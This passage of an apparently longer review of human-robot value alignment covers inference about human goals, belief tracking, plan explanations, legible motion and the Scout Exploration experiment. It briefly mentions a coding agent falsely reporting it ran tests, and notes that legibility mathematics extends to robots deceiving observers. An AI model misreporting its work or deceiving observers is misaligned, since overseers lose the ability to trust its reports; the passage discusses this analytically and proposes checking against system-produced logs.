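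Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculated how far literal inference can go in such cases. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. From the half-built structure, shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that she would certainly do this if she wanted A, and would do it half the time if she wanted B. If b is the probability it gave to A beforehand, the new probability is

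2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.2, it rises only to 0.33. Whenever b starts below one third, it stays below one half after the update, so the robot goes on to build B. This happens even if the robot assumes the person never makes a mistake. She cannot steer it towards A, because placing a block on top would be even stronger evidence for B.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted goal B would have placed the block on top, since that fits only B. If the block is at the side, the robot concludes that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action, one round of this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step and gives an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. The method needs no further rounds, which makes it fast enough to use during a task.

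### People who do not teach

Pragmatic inference depends on the person choosing her actions to be informative. If she is only pursuing her own goal, the robot will infer too much from what she does. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is learning whether it may walk on grass and sees a person take the pavement. A person who was teaching would have crossed the grass if that were allowed, so a pragmatic robot concludes that grass is almost certainly forbidden. But if the person wasn't thinking about the robot, she might have taken the pavement even if grass were allowed.

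The block example shows what is at stake. Suppose shape A is the goal in 20% of cases and the robot knows this. A person who is not teaching and wants B places her block at the side half the time. The chances of getting the right shape are then:

| | The person teaches | The person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan proved that this pattern holds in every game where both players share the same payoff. A pragmatic robot and a teaching person do at least as well as any other pairing, while a pragmatic robot and a person who is not teaching do no better than any other. The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot's strategy is by definition the best reply to a teaching person, so the literal robot can't do better with that person. Second, a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well with it as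 one who does not. Third, the literal robot's strategy is by definition the best reply to a person who is not teaching, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that person. Literal inference is therefore safer when a robot does not know whether the person is teaching.

They also tested the idea on recorded moves from 60 people in a grid game. Each of three tile colours could be safe or cost points, which gave eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The experimenters told the others that a learner would watch their moves, and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the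 literal one, though not significantly.

This is surprising because the pragmatic robot used a model of teaching that earlier researchers had fitted to these same people. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts a pragmatic robot's performance more than a literal one's. Estimating each person's tendency to teach made no difference. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them better at guessing what their teachers mean.

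Yuan, Zhou and colleagues had more success with human teachers. Their participants saw a small map of good, bad and neutral tiles and taught its rewards to a learner. In each round they picked the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing where to go from one tile. A learner that took account of the rejected arrows did significantly better than an ordinary one on every map, although it learned less from people than from a computer teacher. It had no advantage when the teacher picked arrows at random.

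The difference may arise because these teachers chose from a short list, so the learner knew what they had turned down. A person who invents a whole route could have done countless other things. The commander also chooses from a short list, of eight replies, so level 2 is more plausible for the scouts than for a robot that watches someone walk across a field. But she is trying to finish a mission, and may accept a route simply because she likes it.

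Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots have an advantage even if the model of the person is wrong, because they respond more readily to what she does. In the table, the literal robot is right more often when the person isn't teaching, but only because it always builds B. Someone who wants A can never get it from that robot, while the pragmatic robot gives her a way to ask for it. Which of these advantages matters more depends on whether people can learn how the robot interprets them.

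### When the person misjudges what the robot believes

Good teaching also requires knowing what the learner currently thinks. Level 2 assumes that the commander knows the scouts' current weights, but in practice she must guess them. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026, presented at the AAAI conference) includes this guess in its model. The method tracks the robot's belief about what the human wants and, separately, the human's belief about the robot's belief.

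The simulated human's belief starts as 100 guesses at what the robot might believe. The method updates each guess according to the latest actions. When the robot acts again, the method gives more weight to guesses that made its action likely. It then draws a new set of 100, copying the heavier guesses more often and dropping many of the lighter ones. Engineers use this technique, called a particle filter, to track things they can't observe directly, such as the position of a robot with noisy sensors. The simulated human uses the updated guesses to choose actions that correct what the robot seems to have misunderstood.

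Li and colleagues compared the method with three others in ChefWorld and in a grid where both players move to collect rewards. They ran each test ten times. In ChefWorld, the method made the robot more confident of the true recipe than the others did. The pair also earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens (eight recipes with five ingredients, and ten recipes with six). In the grid, the robot's estimates were closest to the true values with this method.

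They also varied how consistently the simulated human chose good actions. With a rationality parameter of 0.5, her choices were so random that the two sets of beliefs never settled. With 1, they settled after about 260 steps, with 5 after about 140, and with 10 after about 80. But the robot estimated her values better at 5 than at 10, so the two players can agree about what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about what the human wants. Li and colleagues infer that a human who nearly always takes the best action gives fewer useful hints.

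Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that a robot learned a person's values best when it expected her to be fairly, but not perfectly, rational, because many different values can lead to the same perfectly rational behaviour.

The tests do not show that the method works with people, because all the humans were simulated. These simulated humans took the robot's actions into account only when the algorithm being tested did, so the methods were not all tested with the same simulated human. Even the fastest setting needed about 80 steps for the beliefs to converge, far more than the scouts' 16 rounds, although a step in ChefWorld is much smaller than a round of proposals.

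### Corrections, words and questions

People can tell a robot more than yes or no. A person who pushes a robot arm lower while it carries a full cup across a table also shows it the direction of the change she wants. The robot can compare the corrected path with its original one and increase the weight of whatever the correction improved, much as the scouts do with an accepted proposal. A push can also mislead the robot, because the lower path may pass closer to her laptop even though she didn't want that. People also correct too late or too strongly. Gombolay describes a method that learns each person's habits in making corrections and compensates for them before the robot learns from the corrections.

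Language can convey several priorities at once. If the commander could tell the scouts to hurry but leave no bombs behind, they would learn more from that one sentence than from several rounds of answers. They would still have to turn her words into weights, and it would still be unclear how much time a bomb is worth. Gombolay also cites research showing that what people say they do in a task can differ from what they do, so a robot may learn more by comparing the two.

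A robot can choose what to learn about by asking a question. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coffee example might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. The scouts' proposals work partly as questions, though the scouts don't choose them for that purpose. Language models could ask in plain words, but they often continue without asking.

### What the replies cannot reveal

However carefully the scouts interpret each answer, they can misjudge what the commander values if their list of goals leaves out something she cares about. Suppose she rejects the detour to the bombs because it would take a noisy robot past a sleeping village. Noise is not among the four goals, so the scouts attribute her answer to the goals they have and lower the weight on bombs from 0.250 to 0.152. If bombs are often near villages, more rejections will lower the weight further. A direct order to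 investigate the bombs would help only if the scouts gave it priority over their own estimate of her values.

Her values may also not be a weighted sum. If she needs ten gold bricks and has no use for an eleventh, she would accept detours for gold early in the mission and refuse them later. A single weight for resources can't represent both preferences, so the robot's estimate would rise and then fall, lagging behind what she wants. Yuan and colleagues write that their method can handle such values if designers replace the weighted sum and its gradient, but the designers would have to know what kind of function to use instead.

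Finally, the proposals may never distinguish between two possible sets of weights. Suppose every proposal trades time against bombs, as in the worked example. A commander with weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0), who cares about exploration, and one with weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2), who cares about gold, would then accept each proposal with the same probability, so no number of answers would tell them apart. Level 2 does not help, because its extra term combines the same differences between plans as level 1. The scouts would have to propose a route that trades exploration against gold, and they may never do so if they always propose the plan that currently looks best.

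## Speaking: how a robot shows what it believes and intends

The commander can correct the scouts' mistakes about her priorities more easily if they tell or show her what they currently believe.

### What a teammate needs to know

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model of what an agent should show the person working with it. The paper defines a transparent interface as one that helps an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning (quoted in Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*).

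The model divides this information into what the agent is doing, why it is doing it, and what it expects next. A scout might report that it is heading for a ridge. It might explain that it gave time half the weight in choosing a route, and that the ridge is the quickest way across. It might also predict that it will arrive in six minutes, with a one in five chance of finding the path blocked. A display can show any of these without the others.

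An agent's reasons matter most when the person knows something the agent does not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that plans around three constraints. An operator who has read an intelligence report may know that one of them is unimportant, but she can tell the agent to ignore it only if she knows the agent considered it.

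They also report an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot through its display. Each person used four versions of the display. The first showed what the robot was doing, and the next three added in turn its reasons, its predictions and its uncertainty. When the display added predictions, people understood the robot's reasons better than when it added only reasons, and they predicted its future state better. They also trusted it more, and their workload did not rise. The effects were modest (η², the share of the variation in scores that the display accounts for, was between 0.06 and 0.10).

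Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Chen, Barnes and colleagues write that performance consistently improved across their studies as agents became more transparent, but this result is an exception. In an earlier target-classification study by Helldin and colleagues, information about uncertainty and sensor accuracy did improve performance and trust, though people decided more slowly and had a higher workload.

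The display also showed the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing, so they could have noticed when the estimate was wrong, but they had no way to correct it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add controls for changing the robot's priorities.

### Proposals

In the scouts' game, a proposal shows the commander the route a scout intends to take. If she rejects it, the scout makes a new plan with the updated weights and carries it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule so that she could not steer the scouts by rejecting routes until they offered the one she wanted.

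The scouts propose the plan they think best, so the commander's answers teach them less than they could. In an example with invented numbers, the scouts think there is an 80% chance that she cares most about time and a 20% chance that she cares most about bombs. They can propose a direct route, which she would accept in either case, or a detour to the bombs.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
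| Chance she accepts if she cares most about time | 90% | 20% |
| Chance she accepts if she cares most about bombs | 60% | 90% |
| Overall chance that she rejects it | 16% | 66% |
| Scouts' confidence in "time" if she accepts | 86% | 47% |
| Scouts' confidence in "time" if she rejects | 50% | 97% |

On average, her answer about the detour would reduce the scouts' uncertainty roughly four times as much. But she would reject two out of three detours, and might well conclude that the scouts don't know what they are doing. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether people react this way.

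A proposal also leaves the commander to guess the reason for it. Participants who saw only proposals estimated the scouts' weights no better at the end of the game than at the start.

### Explanations from templates

The scouts give their reasons by filling in sentence templates with their observations, the state of the map and the value estimate, all supplied by the planner. A brief explanation gives one benefit of a route. For example, "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time" shows the commander that time matters to the scouts. A full explanation also includes what the scouts would give up for that benefit, such as exploration and resources.

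The templates differ in features such as whether they name a target or compare the route with an alternative. After each round, the commander rates her satisfaction with the latest proposals and explanations. The system assumes that her preferences among templates can't be observed directly and can change from round to round. It estimates them from her ratings with a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for such problems, and chooses the template that suits them best.

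Some templates have a shortened form for messages the commander has already received. After several rounds, a scout might replace a sentence about saving time with "faster route". Yuan and colleagues based these short forms on the way a chimpanzee's raised arm comes to stand for the start of play. The short form depends on shared history, so a commander who took over halfway through the mission might not understand it.

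The commander's satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to what she needs to hear, because she may like an explanation that leaves her with the wrong idea. The experimenters measured her understanding more directly by asking her, after every second set of proposals, to estimate the scouts' current weights. Her errors would have shown which weight to mention in the next explanation, but the system used only her satisfaction ratings.

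### Correcting the human's picture of the task

An explanation can also start from what the listener gets wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier systems for justifying a plan only in terms of the machine's own model, a practice they call soliloquy. The plan may still make no sense to a person who has a different model of the task. They propose that the machine suggest changes to the person's model until its plan is the best one under that model.

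Let π be the robot's plan, and let M be the person's picture of the task. An explanation is a set of changes E, all of them true according to the robot, such that

cost(π, M + E) = the lowest cost of any plan in M + E.

*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) uses a looser condition, under which the changes only have to reduce the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the plan the person expects.

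Suppose a scout takes the hill road although the commander expects the bridge road to be faster. The commander does not know that a landslide adds 6 minutes to the bridge road and a flood adds 4, or that a fallen tree adds 3 minutes to the hill road.

| What the commander knows | Bridge road | Hill road | Does the scout's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 10 min | 12 min | No |
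| Landslide | 16 min | 12 min | Yes |
| Flood | 14 min | 12 min | Yes |
| Fallen tree | 10 min | 15 min | No |
| Flood and fallen tree | 14 min | 15 min | No |
| All three | 20 min | 15 min | Yes |

The smallest correction is a single fact, either the landslide or the flood. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats finding such a correction as a search through the facts the robot could tell the person. The robot can try each fact alone, then each pair, and so on. With 20 differences between the two pictures, there are more than a million possible sets of facts, so a large task needs a more efficient search.

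When several corrections are equally small, the robot needs another reason to choose between them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value theoretically equivalent corrections differently. In this example, the landslide is the better choice because the scout's plan will still look best to the commander if she then finds out about the tree, whereas it would look wrong again if she had heard only about the flood.

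The method fails if the robot is mistaken about what the person believes, because it may then correct an error she never made. It also assumes the robot's facts are correct. That is reasonable for a landslide the scout has seen, but a plan can also look wrong to the commander because the scouts have misjudged her weights. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences could count as part of the model in this approach. A scout that treated its own weights as correct would then try to change hers when it should be learning them.

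*Contrastive Explanations* gives the person a more active role. She asks why the robot did not do something else, and her question becomes a constraint on the planning problem. If the commander asked why the scout didn't take the bridge road, the scout could plan a route that uses the bridge and compare it with its own. The robot doesn't have to guess what she misunderstood, but she has to notice something odd and think of an alternative. Yuan and colleagues' scouts could not answer such questions, which the paper lists as future work.

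### Showing priorities through choices

A robot can also show its priorities by letting a person watch it make a few well-chosen decisions. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) studies this approach and draws on machine teaching, which starts with the conclusion a learner should reach and works back to examples that would lead to it.

Suppose a scout puts 60% on time and 40% on resources, and the commander knows how each route scores on both. The scout first chooses a route that scores 9 on time and 3 on resources over one that scores 4 and 9. If w is its weight on time, this choice shows that

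9w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w),

so w is above 0.55. It then turns down a route that scores 7 and 2 for one that scores 5 and 6, which shows that w is below 0.67. After two choices, the commander knows the weight to within about 12 percentage points. A choice between two routes where one was better on both goals would have taught her nothing.

Few people would work out these inequalities during a mission. The examples also take time, and they go out of date when the robot changes its estimate. Carefully chosen examples therefore suit a robot with fixed priorities better than scouts that revise their weights every round.

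### Legible motion

Sometimes a person only needs to know which object a robot is reaching for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. An arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves predictably, but at first an observer can't tell which cup it is reaching for. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes an arm that exaggerates its movement to the right so that people realise sooner that it is reaching for the object on the right.

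To plan such a movement, the robot needs a model of how the observer infers its goal. Suppose she expects efficient motion, so that every 10 cm of detour makes a goal 2.7 times less likely to her. Two cups stand 20 cm apart and 40 cm in front of the robot's hand. Halfway through a straight reach for the right cup, switching to the left one would add a 4.4 cm detour, so she thinks the right cup is 61% likely. If the hand is instead 15 cm to the right of its starting point at that depth, the detour is 4.4 cm for the right cup and 15.8 cm for the left, so she thinks the right cup is 76% likely. This reach is 11% longer than the straight one.

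A robot can exaggerate its path to make its goal clearer, but too much exaggeration is confusing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how surprising the path could be. In their studies with novice users, exaggeration within the limit made the robot's goal clearer. Beyond that limit, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

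The observer must also be able to see the exaggeration. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier methods assumed the observer could always see the robot's whole configuration. But someone sitting directly to the robot's right would hardly notice the hand swing towards her.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that a person and a robot did together. The results suggest that it improved performance and made the work more fluent, and people reported more trust or comfort. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since a robot that can predict what an observer will infer can also mislead that observer.

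### Commands and reasons

When a person and a robot disagree about how to do a task, the robot can tell the person what to do or explain why. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon et al., 2018) compared these approaches in an online task where people worked with videos of a robot, HERB, to carry a table out of a room. They could turn the table so that HERB faced the door or the room. Facing the door was better because it let HERB's sensors detect the exit. Participants did not know this, and the table's starting position made the worse option look closer.

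HERB estimated how likely each person was to switch to its direction after a disagreement, and how likely she was to switch after a command. It updated these estimates from her behaviour and decided whether to keep pulling, speak or give in. In its planner, the better outcome was worth 20 points and the worse one 15, and each step of delay reduced the value by a tenth. Reaching the better outcome two steps late was worth 20 × 0.9² = 16.2 points, but three steps late it was worth 14.6. Holding out for three steps was therefore worse than giving in immediately, even with someone certain to switch.

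The main experiment had 151 participants in three groups, all of whom had initially preferred the worse option. Two follow-up groups of 52 people heard different statements.

| What HERB could say | Participants who switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| A command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |
| Follow-up: "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
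| Follow-up: "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera" | 94% |

Commands worked significantly better than silence or the first statement, which did not differ significantly from each other. Removing "I think" did not help significantly. The sentence about the camera did significantly better than the first statement, but this comparison reused the earlier group's data instead of randomly assigning new participants to both conditions.

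People who worked with the commanding robot trusted it about as much as those who worked with the silent one. Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show the same for the robot that said it thought it knew the best way. One participant wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me". The researchers suggest that people doubted the robot's statement because they could not check it. A driver who hears that her car is braking for an obstacle, however, can check by looking at the road.

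The study does not show that commands are better than good reasons, because Nikolaidis and colleagues did not directly compare the two best results, 100% and 94%, which came from separate experiments. They also counted a switch as success because the robot was always right. A scout with the wrong weights could give an equally clear command, and the commander would be worse off if she obeyed. A concrete reason gives her a chance to notice the mistake.

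### Explaining when the human seems to have another plan

*Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that explains itself when a person seems to be following a different plan. In a cooking game, the robot and a person make a salad together, and the robot plans who does what so that they finish as early as possible. It may plan to cut the lettuce while the person fetches a plate. If she heads for the lettuce basket instead, the robot has to decide whether she needs an explanation.

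It simulates the paths she might take under each possible plan and measures how far her actual path differs from them. It then updates the probability of each plan:

new probability ∝ exp(−diff / T) × λⁿ × old probability.

Here diff is the mismatch between the paths, T determines how much a mismatch counts, and n is the number of times the robot has already explained the plan. Because λ is greater than 1, the robot assumes that each explanation makes her more likely to follow that plan. The robot speaks when the probability that she is following its plan falls below a threshold.

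Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to be fetching the plate or the lettuce. Her path has a mismatch of 1.6 with the plate plan and 0.2 with the lettuce plan. If T is 1, the probability of the plate plan falls to 20%. If the threshold is 30%, this is low enough for the robot to speak. It explains that its goal is to prepare the lettuce and hers is to get the plate, and describes the action each of them should be taking. If λ is 2 and her next movement fits both plans equally well, the probability rises to 33% and the robot stays quiet, although she has done nothing to show that she agrees.

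In a user study with the cooking game, Gao and colleagues found that these explanations significantly improved the collaboration and people's opinion of the robot. The method assumes that the robot knows the best plan, so the result supports explanations in a task where that is true. The researchers also set T and λ by hand.

The robot does not distinguish between someone who doesn't know that she needs a plate and someone who wants to do the jobs in a different order, so it gives both the same explanation. If the person takes the lettuce anyway, the robot makes a new plan around what she has done. But she can't tell it anything in words, because the model includes only messages from the robot to the human.

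### Whether the statement matches the action

A robot's statement about its plan is useful if it helps the listener predict what the robot will do. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) measures such predictions in a user study that simulates an operator meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it is doing. In each of 12 scenarios, participants saw two rooms, several coloured objects and three exits. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of the exits, and in half of the scenarios it also had to recharge. Participants did not know its goal or plan, and made predictions as it described the plan in successive statements. Measuring predictions tests an explanation more directly than asking whether people liked it, because someone can be satisfied with an explanation and still expect the robot to leave by the wrong exit.

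The scouts' design partly ensures that their words match their actions, because their explanations and plans come from the same value estimate. A scout cannot claim to put time first while planning as if gold came first. An explanation can still go out of date, because the scouts revise the estimate as soon as the commander answers.

An agent based on a language model can describe its plans, progress and doubts in its own words, which makes it more flexible than a system that fills in templates. However, nothing in the way it generates text guarantees that its actions will match its descriptions. A coding agent might report that it has tested a program when it has not run it. The person working with it can check the report against a log of the commands it executed, provided that the computer, not the agent, produced the log.

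## The Scout Exploration experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested the scouts with students who played the commander in a web browser. Some students saw only the scouts' proposals, while others also saw reasons for them. The scouts planned and learned in the same way with every student.

### A round of the game

The map has 20 by 20 tiles. The three scouts start in the bottom right corner and look for a safe path to the top left. They can see a tile's contents only from nearby, and the commander sees what they have found so far.

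Each student received one of seven sets of weights at random. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except resources. The weights stayed on the screen, next to the current score for each goal. Yuan (2022), whose dissertation *Communicative Learning* includes the experiment, adds that students saw an overall score calculated with these weights.

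Besides answering the proposals and rating her satisfaction, the student estimated the scouts' weights every second round, using four sliders that always added up to 100%. Every fifth round, she rated her confidence in the scouts and how much she expected their actions to do harm. She also answered an attention-check question. The scouts did not use her estimates or trust ratings.

The students could not have planned the routes themselves. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' planning problem has about 10¹²⁶ possible courses of play, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. A student who sees a route on the map therefore has little idea how it compares with the ones the scouts rejected, unless the scouts tell her.

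### Three groups of students

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned the students to three groups. The proposals-only group saw each route on the map with a sentence such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory". The brief-explanation group also saw the route's main benefit. The full-explanation group saw all of this, plus the route's drawbacks and how the scouts' weights were changing.

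The students came from the University of California's San Diego and Los Angeles campuses and received course credit. The first row of the table shows the number who passed a test on the rules.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test on the rules | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| Also passed the attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| Left after removal of outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 |
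| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |
| Time per round | 81 s | 82 s | 120 s |

Yuan and colleagues dropped 13 of the 148 attentive students because their scores for agreement with the scouts were unusually high or low at some stage of the game. This is a weakness because those scores are the outcome of the experiment, and dropping a few very low ones raises a group's average. Seven of the 13 students were in the full-explanation group, four in the proposals-only group and two in the brief-explanation group.

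### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To compare two sets of weights, Yuan and colleagues ranked the four goals by weight in each set and calculated Kendall's tau. Four goals form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then, without ties,

τ = (C − D) / 6.

If the true order is time, bombs, exploration, resources, and the scouts' order is time, exploration, bombs, resources, then only one of the six pairs, bombs and exploration, is in the wrong order. Tau is then (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a tau of 0.2 means 60% and a tau of 0.5 means 75%. Guessing gives 50% on average. These percentages are approximate for the experiment because at least two of the seven sets of weights contained ties.

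Tau depends only on the order of the weights, not their size. If the true weights are 70, 15, 10 and 5, scouts that estimate 28, 26, 24 and 22 get a perfect score, although they would treat the four goals as nearly equal. Tau also counts every pair equally. Scouts that know the most important goal and guess the order of the rest get three of the six pairs right, plus half of the other three on average, which gives an average tau of 0.5.

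There was no standard measure of how well people understand a robot's reward function. A year earlier, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) had noted that nobody had proposed a comprehensive way to assess this, and suggested a set of tests and metrics.

### What the scouts learned

The scouts' ranking of the goals agreed with the true ranking at a tau of about 0.2 in the proposals-only group, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full explanations. These values correspond to about 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 correctly ordered pairs out of six, where guessing would get three. Explanations therefore helped the scouts order up to one more pair correctly.

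In all three groups, the scouts ended the game with a significantly better ranking than they started with. This was easy to achieve, because they started with equal weights and so had no ranking. Yuan and colleagues report that 60% were correctly ranked after a quarter of the game. With four goals, this figure makes sense only as a share of pairs, and it matches the tau of 0.2 in the weakest group.

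The groups already differed after a quarter of the game, or about four rounds, and the difference lasted until the end. The next table shows the share of the variation in tau that group membership explains (η², calculated here from the published test statistics).

| Progress of the game | Scouts' estimate of the student's weights | Student's estimate of the scouts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | No significant difference reported |
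| 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 75% | 15% | 11% |
| 100% | 15% | 14% |

Removing students from the analysis probably doesn't explain the scouts' results. In the most extreme case, all seven students removed from the full-explanation group would have had a tau of −1, and all four removed from the proposals-only group a tau of 1. If the published figures are averages, including these students would change them from 0.5 and 0.2 to about 0.30 and 0.27. The gap would almost disappear, but this case is very unlikely.

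### What the students learned about the scouts

Only the students who read explanations got better at estimating the scouts' weights, and those with full explanations were the most accurate from the middle of the game on. The full-explanation group's estimates settled after about 50% of the game, compared with 75% for the brief-explanation group.

The two groups settled after about the same number of minutes. The group with full explanations settled halfway through a 32.3-minute game, at about 16 minutes, and the other group settled three quarters of the way through a 22.5-minute game, at about 17 minutes. Full explanations reduced the number of rounds students needed to understand the scouts, but students spent longer on each round.

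Full explanations had a large advantage over proposals alone, about one standard deviation, which was very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001 at each of the last three stages). Their advantage over brief explanations was about half a standard deviation, with weaker evidence. The P values of 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031 were below the threshold of 0.05, but none would be below 0.017, the threshold under a common correction for comparing three pairs of groups.

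A student could also estimate the scouts' weights well without understanding the scouts, by assuming that they want what she wants and entering her own weights. Her tau would then equal the scouts' own tau, which was about 0.2 without explanations and 0.5 with full ones. She would appear to understand the scouts better in the full-explanation group only because the scouts there had learned more about her. This could account for part of the difference between students with and without explanations. It is less likely to explain the difference between full and brief explanations, because the scouts learned about equally well in those two groups.

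### How explanations helped the scouts learn

The most important result is that scouts that explained themselves learned more from the feedback they received. Their learning algorithm used only the students' acceptances and rejections, so the explanations could help only by changing those answers. The number of answers hardly differed, at about 46 per game with proposals only and 49 in each of the other groups, so the answers themselves must have been more informative.

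For example, a commander might care a great deal about bombs, and a scout might propose a detour to a ring of them. If she sees only a coloured line, she may think the detour is a waste of time and reject it, which lowers the scouts' weight on bombs. If the scout tells her that the route is one of the best for investigating bombs, she accepts it, and the weight rises. The scouts then use this better estimate to plan their next proposals, and her answers can improve it further.

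In this example, the explanation helps the commander judge the route. An explanation could also show her what the scouts currently believe about her priorities, so that she can correct them with her answers. Yuan and colleagues emphasise this second benefit, writing that explanations help people understand the scouts' current value estimate and so respond better, which makes the estimate more accurate.

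The timing of the results fits the simpler account better. A quarter of the way through the game, the scouts were already learning more from students with explanations, but those students were not yet measurably better at estimating the scouts' weights. Students with brief explanations did not overtake the proposals-only group at estimating the weights until the end of the game. The timing does not rule out the account that Yuan and colleagues prefer, because students may have noticed early that the scouts gave bombs too little weight without being able to put percentages on it.

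Students who read brief explanations spent about as long on each round as students who saw only proposals, so extra thinking time does not explain why the explanations helped.

Yuan and colleagues found that the scouts learned more, and infer from this that the feedback improved. A more direct test would be to check how often each student accepted the proposals that were good for her assigned weights. Other researchers could try this with the public data, *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022). They could also check how many students entered their own weights when the experimenters asked about the scouts' weights.

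Similarly, a survey of how robots communicate what they have learned from people found that people can teach a robot better, and trust it more, when its designers develop its learning and communication together.

### Why more detail did not help the scouts

Students who received full explanations understood the scouts better than students who received brief ones, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from the first group. Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons.

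One possible explanation is that reading messages from three scouts and studying the map left the students too little attention to use the extra details when they chose their answers. They did take in some of the details, since they spent 120 seconds on each round instead of 82 and estimated the scouts' weights more accurately. If overload was the problem, it must have affected how they applied what they knew.

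The other possible reason is that the students could not express what they had learned. They had only eight possible replies, so a student who knows that the scouts overestimate the importance of gold by 20 percentage points and a student who only senses that they overvalue it would both reject the route to the gold. The scouts can't learn from the first student's extra knowledge because both replies are the same.

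An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by letting students say more, for example by moving a slider to tell the scouts how much more they should care about bombs. If the narrow choice of replies was the obstacle, scouts that give full explanations should then learn more than scouts that give brief ones. If the students were overloaded, a slider would add to their work, and cutting the scouts from three to one should help instead.

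The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The scouts' tau was slightly higher with full explanations (0.5 compared with 0.4). With 45 students in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and it will often miss smaller ones.

### What the experiment did not test

The scouts listened in every group, so the experiment measures the effect of adding explanations to a robot that already listens, but not the effect of listening itself. Scouts in the proposals-only group also showed where they intended to go, so the comparison is between plans with and without reasons.

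Yuan and colleagues did not report how teams performed when the scouts ignored the answers, so the experiment does not test the paper's opening claim about group performance. Comparing only the scouts' estimates would not have been informative, because scouts that ignored the answers would keep a weight of 25% on each goal throughout the game. It is not obvious whether their missions would have gone much worse.

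Better agreement on values does not guarantee a better choice of route. The commander who put 60% on time and 40% on resources preferred the direct route (9 points for time and 3 for resources) to the roundabout one (4 and 9). Scouts that put 52% on time and 48% on resources rank the two goals correctly but choose the roundabout route, because under their weights it scores 6.4 and the direct route scores 6.1. On another part of the map, one route might be better for every goal, and even scouts with the wrong ranking would choose it.

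Gao's *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (2022) describes a separate experiment that did measure performance. It concerned what a robot can do rather than what a person values. In the experiment, 202 people watched simulated robots move their arms, estimated which objects each robot could reach, and then cleared a table with that robot. A team earned the full reward only if the person picked up the two objects the robot could not reach.

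People estimated the robot's reach best when it chose its movements according to what they already believed about that reach. Teams with these robots also earned more than teams whose robots used one of two simpler methods, but not significantly more than teams using the other. Across all teams, people who understood the robot's reach better tended to earn more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.203), accounting for only about 4% of the variation in reward. Understanding a robot's weights may matter more or less in the scouts' game.

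Unlike real commanders, the students could read their exact weights on the screen. Someone with only a rough sense of her priorities would probably answer less consistently. The regular questions about the scouts' weights may also have made the students pay more attention to what the scouts believed.

### No difference in trust

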